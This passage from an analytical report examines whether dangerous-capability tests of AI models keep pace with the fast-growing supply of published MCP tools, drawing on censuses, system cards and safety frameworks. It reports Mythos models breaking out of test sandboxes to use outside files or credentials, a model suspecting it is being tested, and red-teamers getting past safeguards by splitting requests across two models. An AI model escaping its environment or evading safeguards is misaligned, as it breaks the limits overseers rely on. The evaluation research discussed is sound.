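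Other series show that the pace has varied. Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol*, searched GitHub in June 2026 for anything related to MCP. They found 148,919 repositories and kept the 33,319 that had a minimum of activity or users. After a jump in the spring of 2025, the number of new repositories stayed between about 1,200 and 1,800 a month for the rest of the year. Growth in that period was roughly linear, so the total took longer and longer to double. New repositories then rose again, to a peak of 4,026 in March 2026. Roughly half of the repositories date from 2026, so the total doubled in about five and a half months. The true rate was probably somewhat higher, because the newest repositories had had little time to attract users.

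The official registry, a directory run by the MCP project, grew faster. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, found that it grew from 3,510 servers at the end of April 2026 to 18,966 at the end of July, doubling about every five weeks. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, counted 16,548 servers in mid-July and 24,135 on 22 August. By then, the doubling time had lengthened to about ten weeks. Some of this growth may come from publishers registering servers they had already released elsewhere.

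All of these series show new tools or servers appearing much faster than a developer could test them one by one. But testers mainly need to know how fast new functions appear, and none of the four censuses counts functions at two dates. That rate probably differs between fields. Tang and colleagues found 8,213 functions in software development, where the five most common account for only 3.3 per cent of the tools. They found 154 in mathematics, where the top five account for 34.6 per cent. A new mathematics tool is therefore more likely than a new software development tool to repeat an existing function.

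### What people install

Stein also looked at downloads as partial evidence of use. He could match 3,854 servers, with 42,498 tools, to monthly figures from npm and PyPI, the main package indexes for JavaScript and Python. Monthly downloads rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools' share of downloads rose from 27 to 65 per cent, and general-purpose tools' share rose from 41 to 50 per cent.

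Downloads are recorded per server, so Stein counted each download as one use of every tool on that server. Suppose a file server has fifteen tools that change files and five that read them. A thousand downloads then count as 15,000 uses of action tools and 5,000 uses of perception tools, even if every customer only reads files. This method gives more weight to servers with many tools, and nobody knows which tools the agents called.

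Use is also concentrated in a few servers. Thirteen servers, the top 1 per cent, account for 79 per cent of npm downloads, and another thirteen account for 43 per cent of PyPI downloads. If the language model that sorted the tools misclassified one of these servers, the shares for each type of tool could move by several points. Stein had people with advanced degrees in machine learning label samples of 100 items without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with the model on 81 per cent of the labels for action, perception and reasoning, with a kappa of 0.7, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For general-purpose against narrow tools, they agreed on 72 per cent, with a kappa of only 0.3. The nine-point rise in general-purpose tools is therefore much less certain than the rise in action tools, which is large enough that a fair amount of mislabelling would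 not erase it.

Servers with general-purpose tools made up about 21 per cent of published servers throughout the period, but their share of downloads rose because people installed the popular ones more often. Servers from registered companies such as Stripe and GitHub offer under 5 per cent of the tools but received 45 million of the 78 million downloads.

This is mildly reassuring for capability assessments. A test tool set with a browser and a command line omits nearly all individual published tools, but it includes the kinds of tool that make up about half of what people install. It may still lack the accounts and permissions that go with them.

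### Tools written by AI, and tools that pay

The share of new servers showing signs that an AI coding agent had helped write them rose from 6 per cent in January 2025 to 62 per cent by February 2026. Stein searched the first month of each repository's history for traces such as a line crediting an agent as co-author, a configuration file for an agent, or a contribution from an agent's own account. Anthropic's Claude Code accounted for about 69 per cent of the servers with such traces.

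Code that a programmer copies from a chat window leaves no trace, so the method misses some AI help. When Stein ran a commercial detector of AI-written text on 197 repositories, it flagged the README in 85 of them, and his method had caught only 24 of those. However, a programmer may use AI to write the README but not the code, or the reverse. Part of the increase may also come from programmers moving from chat windows to agents that sign their work. Even so, AI help had clearly become normal by early 2026. It speeds up the supply of tools for now but may eventually reduce the number of public ones, because an agent that can write what it needs on the spot has no reason to look for a published tool.

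Stein uses payments as an example of high-stakes tools. The number of servers that can handle payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. This 34-fold increase is slightly less than the 36-fold increase in tools as a whole. Some servers prepare a payment link for a person to approve, some pay through a company such as PayPal, and others transfer cryptocurrency directly, which is hard to reverse. One of Stein's examples of the last kind takes the private key to the user's wallet and can then send money without further approval. The server matters here because it comes with a credential, as in the argument about permissions above. Financial occupations have more action tools than the general pattern would predict from their stakes. In medicine, by contrast, Stein found tools that process images but none that authorise prescriptions.

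### Dead servers

All of these totals include many entries that do not work. On MCP.so, the largest directory in the study by Guo and colleagues, 43 per cent of the listed servers passed their filters, and on MCP Market only 26 per cent did. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, also from 2025, reports 67,057 servers, eight times the total in Guo and colleagues' study. It drew on six sources, four of which Guo and colleagues also used.

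Afsar tried to start 400 servers, drawn at random from those in the official registry that come from npm and run on the user's own computer. Of these, 48.8 per cent started and answered, 13.3 per cent asked for credentials, which Afsar did not supply, and 37.5 per cent failed to start. He tried each server once and repaired nothing, so a patient user would get more of them working. The sample also covered only one type of server, which made up 31 per cent of the registry. In a hand-picked set of well-known servers, two-thirds started, which suggests that researchers who study popular servers get too favourable a picture. Tang and colleagues read code without running it, so their 1.3 million tools must include many on servers that no longer start.

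### Copies and alternatives

According to Tang and colleagues, 98.5 per cent of tools have at least one alternative that performs the same function, and 74 per cent have at least twenty. For example, eighteen tools send email through Gmail. Each function has 16 tools on average, so covering every function takes far less testing than covering every tool.

Some MCP repositories contain code copied from others. In *Evaluating Tool Cloning in Agentic-AI Ecosystems*, Kim, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared the code of 7,508 repositories on two measures of similarity, leaving out pairs by the same developer. In the most similar band on each measure, 12 and 17 of the 20 pairs inspected in each were real copies, but those bands contain only 758 and 517 of more than 29 million pairs. In a less similar band of 107,481 pairs, 5 of 20 were copies, so there may be tens of thousands of copied pairs,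 although the sample is too small to say how many. Kim and colleagues also found that ten developers had written 27.6 per cent of the tools.

Afsar found no near-duplicate descriptions by different authors among the 2,756 distinct tools in his sample, which seems to contradict this. However, his 195 working servers were less than 3 per cent of the pool he drew from, so if a tool had one copy somewhere in that pool, the sample would probably not contain it. He also compared only wording, so he would have missed tools that do the same job but are described differently, probably including most of the eighteen Gmail tools. For a tester, tools written independently to do the same job are much the same as copies.

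For each tool, Cohere found the closest task in O\*NET, the US government's database of what people do in their jobs, and asked a language model whether the tool could carry out the whole task. Only 2.6 per cent could, which looks more dramatic than any of the figures above. Of 923 occupations, 419 had no matching tools.

This is a poor measure of what agents can reach. When Cohere grouped the unmatched tools into 1,136 kinds of work, 693 were parts of a recorded task. A tool that reads a file and another that saves a change both fail the test, but an agent with both can edit documents. A further 411 combined parts of several tasks, and many other tools help agents run, for instance by finding other agents or managing their sessions. The test suits its purpose, which was to identify work that developers had automated from end to end, but it is too strict for capability assessments. Much dangerous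 work isn't anybody's job, so O\*NET would also be a poor guide to it.

### The functions that only one tool performs

Nearly every tool has an alternative, but about a quarter of the functions (24.8 per cent, or some 14,600) have only one tool. These 14,600 tools make up just 1.5 per cent of all tools because the common functions have so many tools each. A random sample of 220 tools would include only three or four of them, and a sample chosen by popularity might well include none.

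Tang and colleagues found that 47.5 per cent of the repositories behind these tools had been updated within the previous 90 days, compared with 39.3 per cent of the other repositories, and that organisations owned a slightly larger share of them. The tools therefore aren't simply neglected experiments. Tang and colleagues give cryptographic proofs and managing pronunciation dictionaries as examples of what the tools do. Some of the tools may serve the special needs of one organisation.

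The number of such functions depends on how finely the researchers divided the tools. Their procedure accepted single-tool categories as functions without further checks, and about one tool in eight was misplaced. A tool that belongs with twenty others but ended up alone would therefore count as a new function. The finer divisions can also be irrelevant to a test. MCPacific treats sending mail through Gmail as its own function, but a different mail provider would hardly hinder an agent that can write a convincing fraudulent email.

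Even when only one published tool performs a function, an agent may be able to perform it without that tool. Chidambaram and colleagues cite an earlier study of 116 official servers, in which 92 per cent of the tools only passed requests to an existing API, and a typical server exposed just 19 per cent of what its API could do. An agent with a command line and the right credentials could use the rest of the API too. The rare functions are a good reason not to choose test tools by popularity alone, but the censuses don't show how many of them would give an agent with a command line something new, or how many are relevant to a dangerous capability.

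### Two-thirds software, or a seventh?

Stein classifies 67 per cent of tools as software and IT, while Tang and colleagues classify 15 per cent as software development and conclude that MCP has expanded beyond that field. A test set of programming tools would represent most published tools by Stein's figure, but only a small share by Tang and colleagues' figure.

Most of the gap probably comes from how the two studies categorise tools. Stein sorted tools into twelve broad groups of work, one of which covers designing, running and maintaining all IT systems. Tang and colleagues used 18 domains based on the marketplaces' headings, with separate ones for infrastructure, data, security, the web and artificial intelligence. Stein counts a tool that queries a database as IT work, but Tang and colleagues may well count it as "data". Infrastructure alone adds another 11 per cent to Tang and colleagues'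 software share, and the other technical domains would raise it further.

Cohere's data help to separate the two explanations. They cover about as many servers as MCPacific, but Cohere classified tools by O\*NET tasks, as Stein did, and also found that computing accounts for most of those that match any occupation. Only 2.6 per cent of the tools passed the strict test, so this comparison is suggestive at best. The sources must also matter to some extent, because Stein drew mainly on GitHub, where most people who give stars are programmers, while Tang and colleagues included many marketplaces with a wider public. The difference is therefore not evidence that software's share fell between February and October 2026.

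### Monitoring what people publish

Stein proposes that governments monitor published tools for early signs of what agents will soon do. An unofficial server for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024. Anthropic built the same connection into its own product four months later, and OpenAI did so after eight months. In a summary for the AI Security Institute, Stein describes a trial with the UK's financial authorities that focused on payments. The institute, which has worked with the Bank of England on the project, now has a dashboard of monthly installations, according to the summary. Stein sees the method as a cheap first scan. If it finds something important, officials can interview companies or ask AI providers for usage data. Developers could use the same few months' notice to choose tools for their next round of tests.

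*Same Name, Different Server* (2026) examined all 72,606 version records in the official registry in August 2026 and found no tool definitions, because the registry's format has no place for them. Bharti found that three-quarters of the entries he could follow for long enough did not change over 89 days, but he too could see only the entries, not the tools behind them. A server's tools can change while its entry stays the same, so anyone monitoring the tools would have to connect to the servers regularly and request their tool lists.

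Stein regards his totals as a lower bound because companies also build tools for their own use and never publish them. Downloads may show what developers are trying out rather than what they rely on every day. A list of tools also reveals less as people use more general-purpose tools, since the same browser can be used to book a flight or commit fraud. He suggests also tracking published skills, written workflows that show what people want a general-purpose tool to do. He expects the census method to stop working altogether if agents come to write their own tools as they need them.

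### Private servers, real calls and working tools

The private servers probably differ most from the public collection. Cohere expects them to handle much of the back-office work that its census missed. They also connect agents to payrolls, customer records and internal networks, where a mistake or an attack would do the most damage. Publishers are also increasingly keeping the code of their public servers private. By August 2026, half of the servers in the official registry ran only on the publisher's machines, up from 43 per cent five weeks earlier, according to Afsar. Users do not download these servers, and Tang and colleagues could not read their code, so download counts and source-code counts cover a shrinking share of servers.

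None of the four censuses records which tools agents call. One installation may lead to a million calls or to none, and only the companies that run the models or the servers have the call counts.

Models may also use a published tool badly. Half of the MCP tools that Kim and colleagues examined had descriptions of ten tokens or fewer, which gives a model little information about how to use them. The way the host presents the tools matters too, since Tang and colleagues found that models completed more tasks when the same tools were sorted by function instead of listed together. In the notation used earlier, a census can list candidates for the tool set T, but it doesn't measure the success rate C that a model would reach with them.

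## Developers' documents: the tools used in tests and the rules for testing again

When a company releases a new AI model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's capabilities, the tests the company ran and its conclusions. System cards are the best public record of the tools that testers chose. The larger companies also publish safety frameworks, which set out in advance which capabilities they regard as dangerous and how they will test for them. These frameworks, and the laws that now refer to them, largely determine whether a developer has to test a model again when better tools appear.

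### The tools in one system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September, covers two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5.1 is the public version, with safeguards that block dangerous requests in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 is a less restricted version for vetted organisations. For the tests below, Anthropic mostly used Mythos or an earlier version trained not to refuse, to find out what the underlying model could do.

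Anthropic treats the model as able to help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological or chemical weapon. It concluded that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon, replace Anthropic's own researchers, or carry out a complete cyber operation by itself with new methods of attack. A later tool could overturn these last three conclusions.

| Area | Test | What the model had | What Anthropic leaves unsaid |
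|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Experts and non-experts plan attacks, or a defence against an engineered crop disease | Web search and research tools | Which research tools |
| Biology | Two long virology tasks | An agent setup from earlier system cards | The tools in that setup |
| Biology | Designing RNA sequences | A container with scientific Python libraries and a graphics processor (GPU) | Whether it had internet access |
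| Biology | Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble | A GPU and machine-learning libraries, without internet; in some runs, a protein model or training data | – |
| AI research | CoBench: finding the causes of real engineering faults | A snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs, messages and documents | The tools for searching it |
| AI research | Three tasks run by the evaluator METR | Access to the model for ten working days | The tools in each task |
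| Cyber | ExploitBench: exploiting 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | A vulnerable copy, the patch and the benchmark authors' own scaffold | Other security programs; internet access |
| Cyber | OSS-Fuzz: finding and exploiting flaws in open-source programs | A fully patched copy and a starting point for feeding it inputs | The same |
| Cyber | Firefox 147: exploiting known crashes | A container with the browser's JavaScript engine | The same |
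| Cyber | ExploitGym: exploiting 869 known flaws | Source code, an input that triggers the flaw, and a container | The same |

A container is a software environment closed off from the rest of the machine. Anthropic does not mention third-party MCP servers in connection with any of these tests.

The conclusion about AI research depends least on the test tool set, because Anthropic's most important evidence was its own staff's experience. They had used the model extensively in their daily work before release, presumably with their usual tools, and it did not seem close to replacing them. The danger would also arise inside the company. Those who might connect a powerful new tool are colleagues of those who assess the model, so the assessors are less likely to miss it.

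The cyber tests support their conclusion less directly. All four involve exploiting flaws in individual programs, but a complete operation would probably also need servers to work from, stolen logins and perhaps a convincing email to an employee. Anthropic also runs tasks on ransomware, data theft and the remote control of infected machines, but it uses them to test whether an attacker can get past Fable's safeguards. The argument that new tools don't let an agent do anything it couldn't already do online from the command line also applies only partly here. It depends on the agent having internet access and the relevant permissions, and Anthropic doesn't specify either for its cyber containers.

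In the virus-shell test, Anthropic gave the same model different tools. The model had to predict which altered shells of a harmless virus used in gene therapy would assemble correctly. In one condition, it had only its own reasoning and the usual software. In another, it could also use ESM-2, a published model trained on protein sequences. In three more, it received a collection of sequences and had to train a protein model itself. These three conditions are unusual because they test whether a model can build a specialist tool it was not given. If it can, leaving that tool out of the test matters much less.

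Anthropic set its threshold for a notable result in the condition with the fewest resources, where the model had to beat a simple use of ESM-2 by reasoning alone. This is a sensible way to measure knowledge of biology, but it doesn't show how high the success rate could go with better tools. Anthropic made a similar compromise on ExploitBench by using the benchmark's standard scaffold instead of its in-house one, which makes results easier to compare between models but may not bring out any model's best performance.

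Anthropic does test with large sets of tools. The same card includes results for a version of Toolathlon, a benchmark whose original edition offered 604 tools across 32 applications, most of them through MCP servers. Those results appear among the tests of professional work, alongside office documents and legal tasks. Anthropic also puts its computer-use and multi-agent benchmarks in the chapter on general capabilities. It therefore tests whether MCP tools make the model more useful, but the card gives no sign that the tests behind its conclusions on weapons and hacking used them.

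### Product faults and unintended tools

A test can understate a model's ability when the tools work badly. Anthropic released the next version on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In that version's biology exercise, teams had 16 hours to solve a difficult scientific problem with the model's help. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's observation that the teams ran into significant operational problems. Anthropic attributed these to particular products and the use of tools, not necessarily to the model. Repairing the products could improve the teams' results without any change to the model.

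A model can also find tools that testers did not mean to provide. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, one of Anthropic's partners saw the model exploit a flaw in its closed environment to read files outside it. Anthropic then tested for this deliberately. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a weakened environment, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the environment in 39 per cent of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. Such an escape would make a model look more capable in a test than its official tools allow, so it does not cause false all-clears. However, the model may have used tools that its system card does not list.

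Compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 also more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested. This could make simulated tools less informative, because a mailbox full of invented messages may reveal that it is a test, and a model may behave differently when it suspects a test than when it believes the mailbox is real.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's framework. It says Astra can find unknown flaws and develop new ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". A new security tool can't make this conclusion wrong, because it already assumes good tools. A conclusion that the model fell short of Critical would have been much more vulnerable to new tools.

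The change log of Astra's system card also shows that OpenAI (2026) added an appendix about a new product on 29 September, less than four weeks after the model's release. The product is Dots, always-on agents that run on Astra and, by OpenAI's account, use existing model and agent capabilities. OpenAI still thought the new way of using those capabilities belonged in the safety document. However, Dots were OpenAI's own product, so it knew about them in advance and decided when to launch them.

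### Samples from a million tools

Public benchmarks built on MCP contain many more tools than these containers appear to, but they are tiny beside the published supply. Tang and colleagues list their sizes next to their own count of 1,328,233 tools:

| Benchmark | Servers | Tools | Published tools for each tool in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCPToolBench++ | 12 | 87 | 15,300 |
| MCP-Universe | 11 | 133 | 10,000 |
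| MCP-Atlas | 36 | 220 | 6,000 |
| MCP-Bench | 28 | 250 | 5,300 |
| LiveMCPBench | 70 | 527 | 2,500 |
| MCP-Zero | 308 | 2,797 | 475 |
| MCP-Flow | 1,166 | 11,536 | 115 |

MCP-Zero and MCP-Flow have the two largest tool collections. MCP-Zero tests whether an agent can find the right tool when it needs one, while MCP-Flow uses its tools to generate both training data and tests.

Even with ratios like these, a test set could in principle represent all the available tools if it were a random sample, as a poll of a thousand people can represent millions of voters. But benchmark designers pick tools by hand, usually from servers that work reliably. A random sample would also only estimate how much an average tool helps, while C\*, the highest success rate anyone reaches, depends on the most helpful tools for a particular dangerous task.

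Suppose one published tool would push a model over a threshold. A random sample of 220 tools would include it about once in 6,000 attempts. If 15 other tools did the same job, which would be typical of the functions Tang and colleagues found, the sample would include at least one of the 16 about once in 380. Testers therefore have to look for tools that matter to the threshold and choose at least one from each relevant class.

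The classes have to reflect what a tool lets a model do. A reasonable starting list would be running code, searching the web, reading private records, writing to people in a user's name, spending money and controlling equipment. Anthropic's tests for Mythos 5.1 cover the first three. CoBench covers private records by giving the model a large collection of the company's internal messages and documents. The virus-shell test also gives it a specialist scientific model to use. Anthropic mentions no mailbox, payment account or laboratory equipment in the tests behind its conclusions on weapons and cyber operations.

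Human testers fill part of this gap. In the biology exercises, a person works with the model and could write the emails or operate the equipment. But these exercises end with a written plan, which experts rate for feasibility. A model that can check its plan against real laboratory results might do better than one that can't, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons includes verifying and validating the design. An automated test measures whether the model can design DNA fragments that get past the screening at companies that make DNA to order. It also ends with a design, and Anthropic intends to drop it because the scores may not show whether the fragments would work.

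Coverage by class also works only if the tools within a class are close substitutes. One search engine can probably stand in for another, but a security tool may be a poor substitute for one that automates a step the model usually gets wrong. Finding out whether such differences are large requires experiments, not just a list of the tools used in a test.

### Margins for tools that do not exist yet

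Several developers acknowledge in their frameworks that a model may perform better after release. In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised that, when preparing the test version of a model, it would take into account the tools and scaffolds in "the current ecosystem" that an attacker might use. This is one of the more relevant promises because it covers third-party tools, but "current" limits it to what exists at the time of the test.

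In its framework of the same month, Google DeepMind plans a little further ahead. The company tries to equip its models with suitable scaffolds and other additions, so that it assesses the systems people are likely to build. It also sets an alert threshold below each critical capability level. A model that reaches the threshold might reach the critical level before the next round of tests, so the company has to act early.

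OpenAI's April 2025 framework treats the results of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for staff to forecast informally how much the results would improve with further training and elicitation before the next full round of tests. In these documents, none of the four companies gives a figure for the improvement it expects from better tools.

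A margin needs such a figure. Suppose a developer treats a model as dangerous when its measured success rate reaches τ − δ, where τ is the real threshold and δ is the margin. The test can then give a false all-clear only if

C\* − C₀ > δ

In words, users would have to improve on the test result by more than the margin. The right margin, δ, depends on how quickly tools and scaffolds improve the success rate and how long the developer waits before testing again. If they add two percentage points a month, a developer that tests every two months needs a margin of four points. If nobody tests the model again for three years, the margin has to be 72 points. With a threshold of 50 per cent, that would classify even a model that failed every task as dangerous.

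The two-point rate is invented, and real progress would be less steady. A single excellent tool could add ten points in a week, and then there might be no gains for months. But the example shows why a margin can work well for a model that the company tests often and poorly for one it never tests again. A wide margin also restricts models that would never have crossed the real threshold.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, argue for margins because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, and note that better scaffolds can make new protective measures necessary even when the model's own capabilities have not changed. They scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest at 8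 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent.

The median score on risk analysis and evaluation, the part that deals with thresholds, was 17 per cent. A company that matched the best performer on every criterion in that part would still have scored only 39 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Outsiders therefore find it hard to judge a margin, because they don't know exactly what it is supposed to protect.

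These scores measure written commitments, not what companies do. A company may test more or less carefully than it has promised. Stelling and colleagues also had to use their own judgement in scoring, and standards from the nuclear industry are demanding for a field this young. The scores suggest that outsiders can't reliably use the frameworks to predict how a company will respond when better tools appear, but they don't show that the tests themselves are bad.

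### Acting before the threshold

Anthropic uses something close to a margin but doesn't put a number on it. It is not fully confident that Mythos 5.1 can help make known weapons, but it applies the protections for models that can. It concluded that the model falls short of the threshold for new weapons, yet it restricts access to advanced biology work more tightly than it did for weaker models. In cybersecurity, it placed the model in the lower of two tiers but added safeguards because the model's results were getting closer to the higher tier.

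This precaution reduces the harm from a mistaken test. If a new tool took Mythos 5.1 over the threshold for new weapons, Anthropic's conclusion would be wrong, but some of the relevant protections would already be in place. For known weapons, there is no finding of safety that a new tool could overturn. The same is true of Astra's cyber rating. OpenAI planned to let a small group of testers use the model for its most advanced cybersecurity work first.

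Once a developer accepts that a model is dangerous, the main question is whether its safeguards hold, which can also depend on what people combine with the model. Trajectory Labs, hired by Anthropic, spent about 74 hours trying to get exploits for publicly known flaws out of Fable 5.1. It did not get a complete exploit from Fable alone. In four sessions, however, the testers produced one by dividing the work into harmless-looking requests and using a second, less capable model for the parts Fable would not provide. Anthropic expects that less capable models could produce comparable results on their own. Still, the example shows that testing safeguards one conversation at a time can miss what an attacker might assemble from several.

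Anthropic also gives a reason to think that better tools would not change its conclusion on new biological weapons. The model's weaknesses there included a lack of original ideas and poor strategic judgement. Better scaffolds and prompts reduced its failures somewhat, but the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained even after persistent effort. If that is right, a tool that supplies more data or automates a laboratory step would not remove the main obstacle. The argument is plausible for most tools, but weaker for one that can test thousands of unoriginal ideas and find the few that work, because a model with such a tool may need less judgement.

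### What triggers a new assessment

A programmer with no connection to any AI company could publish an MCP server that makes an existing model much better at navigating company networks. The model's developer would have changed nothing and might not know the server exists.

At Anthropic, the April server would not trigger any fixed step. The company publishes a system card with each new model and regularly publishes a risk report on all its models. The August 2026 report covered the company's models and actions up to 15 July. Staff could take the April server into account in the next risk report if they had noticed it. The reports therefore give Anthropic an occasion to reassess old models without a new release, but they do not require it to rerun particular tests with new tools.

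Anthropic's 2024 policy had a more definite rule, which required a full assessment once six calendar months' worth of further training and other elicitation methods had accumulated. New tools improve elicitation no matter who writes them, so a calendar trigger is useful when nobody can measure the improvement directly. The thresholds can also change between reports. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A reader comparing successive reports therefore has to check whether the company changed its thresholds as well as its models.

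OpenAI's 2025 framework requires a reassessment when the company changes deployment conditions so much that its earlier findings no longer reasonably apply, for example by releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. An MCP server published by someone else would not trigger this rule, because it is not a change by OpenAI. The company also promised to follow developments in elicitation and reassess its tests as needed. That could cover the April server, but OpenAI decides when reassessment is needed. Stelling and colleagues found similar discretionary language in most of the frameworks they studied, often for decisions as important as pausing development.

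European rules come closest to covering the case. Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, and they can show compliance by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Under the Code, a model's "affordances" include its access to tools. Signatories must update their report on a model if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their argument for its safety no longer holds. The Code's examples of such grounds include a material change in the model's capabilities or affordances, such as through access to additional tools, and developments that undermine the validity of earlier tests.

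Those examples don't require the developer to have made the change, so the April server could trigger an update if its effect was material and the developer had grounds to believe so. One more courier service would not trigger an update. The developer would also have to find out about the server. The Code suggests monitoring a model after release by watching software repositories and public forums, and the developer could also use Stein's monthly count of tools.

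The Code also requires signatories to update the report on their most capable models at least every six months. They are exempt if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed, or if they will release a more capable model within a month. A developer might claim the first exemption because it had made no changes itself. That reading would be questionable for a model that users can connect to any MCP server, given how the Code treats access to tools.

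California's SB 53 is narrower. Large developers must publish a safety framework and review it every year. They must also publish a report before or when they deploy a frontier model that is new or substantially modified. A third party's tool is not a frontier model, so its release does not trigger this requirement. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, broadly follows California's approach. Both laws require developers to report serious safety incidents, so a regulator might learn of the April server after it had contributed to one.

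A voluntary promise can still become binding in California. Stelling and colleagues note that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promised to retest its models whenever important new tools appeared could therefore be fined for failing to do so. The risk of a fine gives the promise some force, but it also gives companies a reason to word their promises vaguely.

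### A new model every month

Developers might reply that they release models so often that formal triggers hardly matter. Anthropic's record in 2026 supports this. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is dated 9 June. Cards followed for Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June, Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Including the release of 9 November, Anthropic made six releases in 153 days, or about one every 31 days. The longest gap was 48 days.

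In 48 days, the supply of tools would grow by about 55 per cent at the rate Stein measured up to February 2026, or by about 22 per cent at the slower growth rate of MCP repositories on GitHub. Still, far fewer tools would appear between two tests than over a year or two, and a developer would need only a modest margin to allow for them.

A test of a new model can also provide evidence about an older one. If the new model is at least as capable at the task and stays below the threshold with the latest tools, the older model probably would too. This inference is imperfect because models rarely improve evenly. For example, Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than the older Opus 5 on CoBench, although Anthropic thought Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more useful for that kind of work in practice. The inference is fairly safe if the new model is much more capable at the task than the older one.

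The new model's tests no longer provide this reassurance once it crosses the threshold. A strong model's failure suggests that a weaker one would fail too, but its success doesn't show whether the weaker one would succeed. OpenAI's finding that Astra reached the Critical level therefore doesn't show whether the company's earlier models would reach it with the tools of late 2026. OpenAI would have to test those models again to find out. As new models cross more thresholds, their tests provide less evidence that the older models are safe.

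Older models stay in use, sometimes for the requests that matter most. When Fable 5.2 blocks a cybersecurity request, Anthropic passes it to Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security. Blocked biology requests go to Opus 5. Anthropic reasoned that the public version of Fable 5.1 gave users no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 did, because the safeguards sent all such tasks in its tests to Opus 4.8. The assessment of Opus 4.8 therefore remains important long after its release. If new tools have made Opus 4.8 more dangerous, tests of Mythos would reveal it only indirectly.

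Not every new release is fully tested either. Anthropic may skip the most laborious tests, such as trials of how much a model helps people, for a model that does not advance the frontier. It described Sonnet 5 as such a model and judged Opus 5 no more capable overall than Fable 5. Skipping these tests is reasonable if only the model matters, because a weaker model is unlikely to change the conclusion, but less so if powerful new tools have appeared since the last full test. Those tools could raise the success rate of a model no better than its predecessor.

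Repeating a test also doesn't update its tools. Anthropic has revised its tests in response to rising scores. It retired a benchmark called CyberGym and stopped running some of its automated AI-research tasks because models had become too good at them. But if a developer uses the same container for each new model, it measures C(m₂, s₀, T₀, e₀), then C(m₃, s₀, T₀, e₀), and so on. The model changes while the tool set stays the same, so even monthly tests could miss the effect of two years of new tools.

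Frequent releases help least with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A new version doesn't remove the old one from people's computers. If a later tool makes the old model dangerous, the developer cannot withdraw it or add safeguards that users can't remove. The first assessment therefore has to account for tools released over many years.

OpenAI tried to allow for this before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It trained the larger model to perform as well as possible on dangerous biology and cybersecurity tasks, with a web browser for the biology work and a coding environment for the cyber work. This approximates what a determined user might achieve by retraining the model. The browser and coding environment also represent many other tools well. But OpenAI measured performance with the tools available in 2025, and anyone with a copy of the weights can now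 run the model with tools released in 2026.

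## Experiments that compare a model with and without added tools

Experiments that change only a model's tools measure the gain from the additions. In the notation used earlier, this gain is

G = C(m, s₀, T₁, e₀) − C(m, s₀, T₀, e₀)

This difference, G, combines two effects. Let a be the share of tasks that the agent completes only with the added tools, and b the share it completes only without them. Tasks with the same result either way cancel out, so G = a − b. Tools increase a when they give the agent access to something it needs or spare it difficult steps. They increase b when they distract the agent or lead it to a worse method.

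Researchers have reported results ranging from large gains to clear losses from adding tools. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in the tasks they chose and in what the agents could already do without the added tools.

### Ready-made tools for agents with a mouse

*OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) added 158 tools for seven common applications to OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in real desktop programs, such as copying a spreadsheet column to a new sheet. In the original benchmark, agents looked at the screen and chose from eleven basic actions, including clicking, dragging and typing. After the addition, they could choose a basic action or a tool at every step. Installing an extension in a code editor took at least four steps with the mouse but one with a tool.

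The researchers ran 361 tasks three times in each condition, with limits of 15 and 50 steps. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without and with the tools.

| Agent | 15 steps | 50 steps | Gain at 50 steps (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 8.3 → 20.4 | 12.8 → 25.2 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.4 → 20.5 | 13.3 → 27.2 | 13.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 11.4 → 15.8 | 13.9 → 14.8 | 0.9 |
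| Qwen3-VL | 25.4 → 31.3 | 33.8 → 39.1 | 5.3 |
| Seed1.5-VL | 27.9 → 32.0 | 34.0 → 38.4 | 4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30.2 → 35.3 | 40.1 → 43.3 | 3.2 |
| Agent-S2.5 (o3 with a helper model) | 36.7 → 42.1 | 47.1 → 49.5 | 2.4 |

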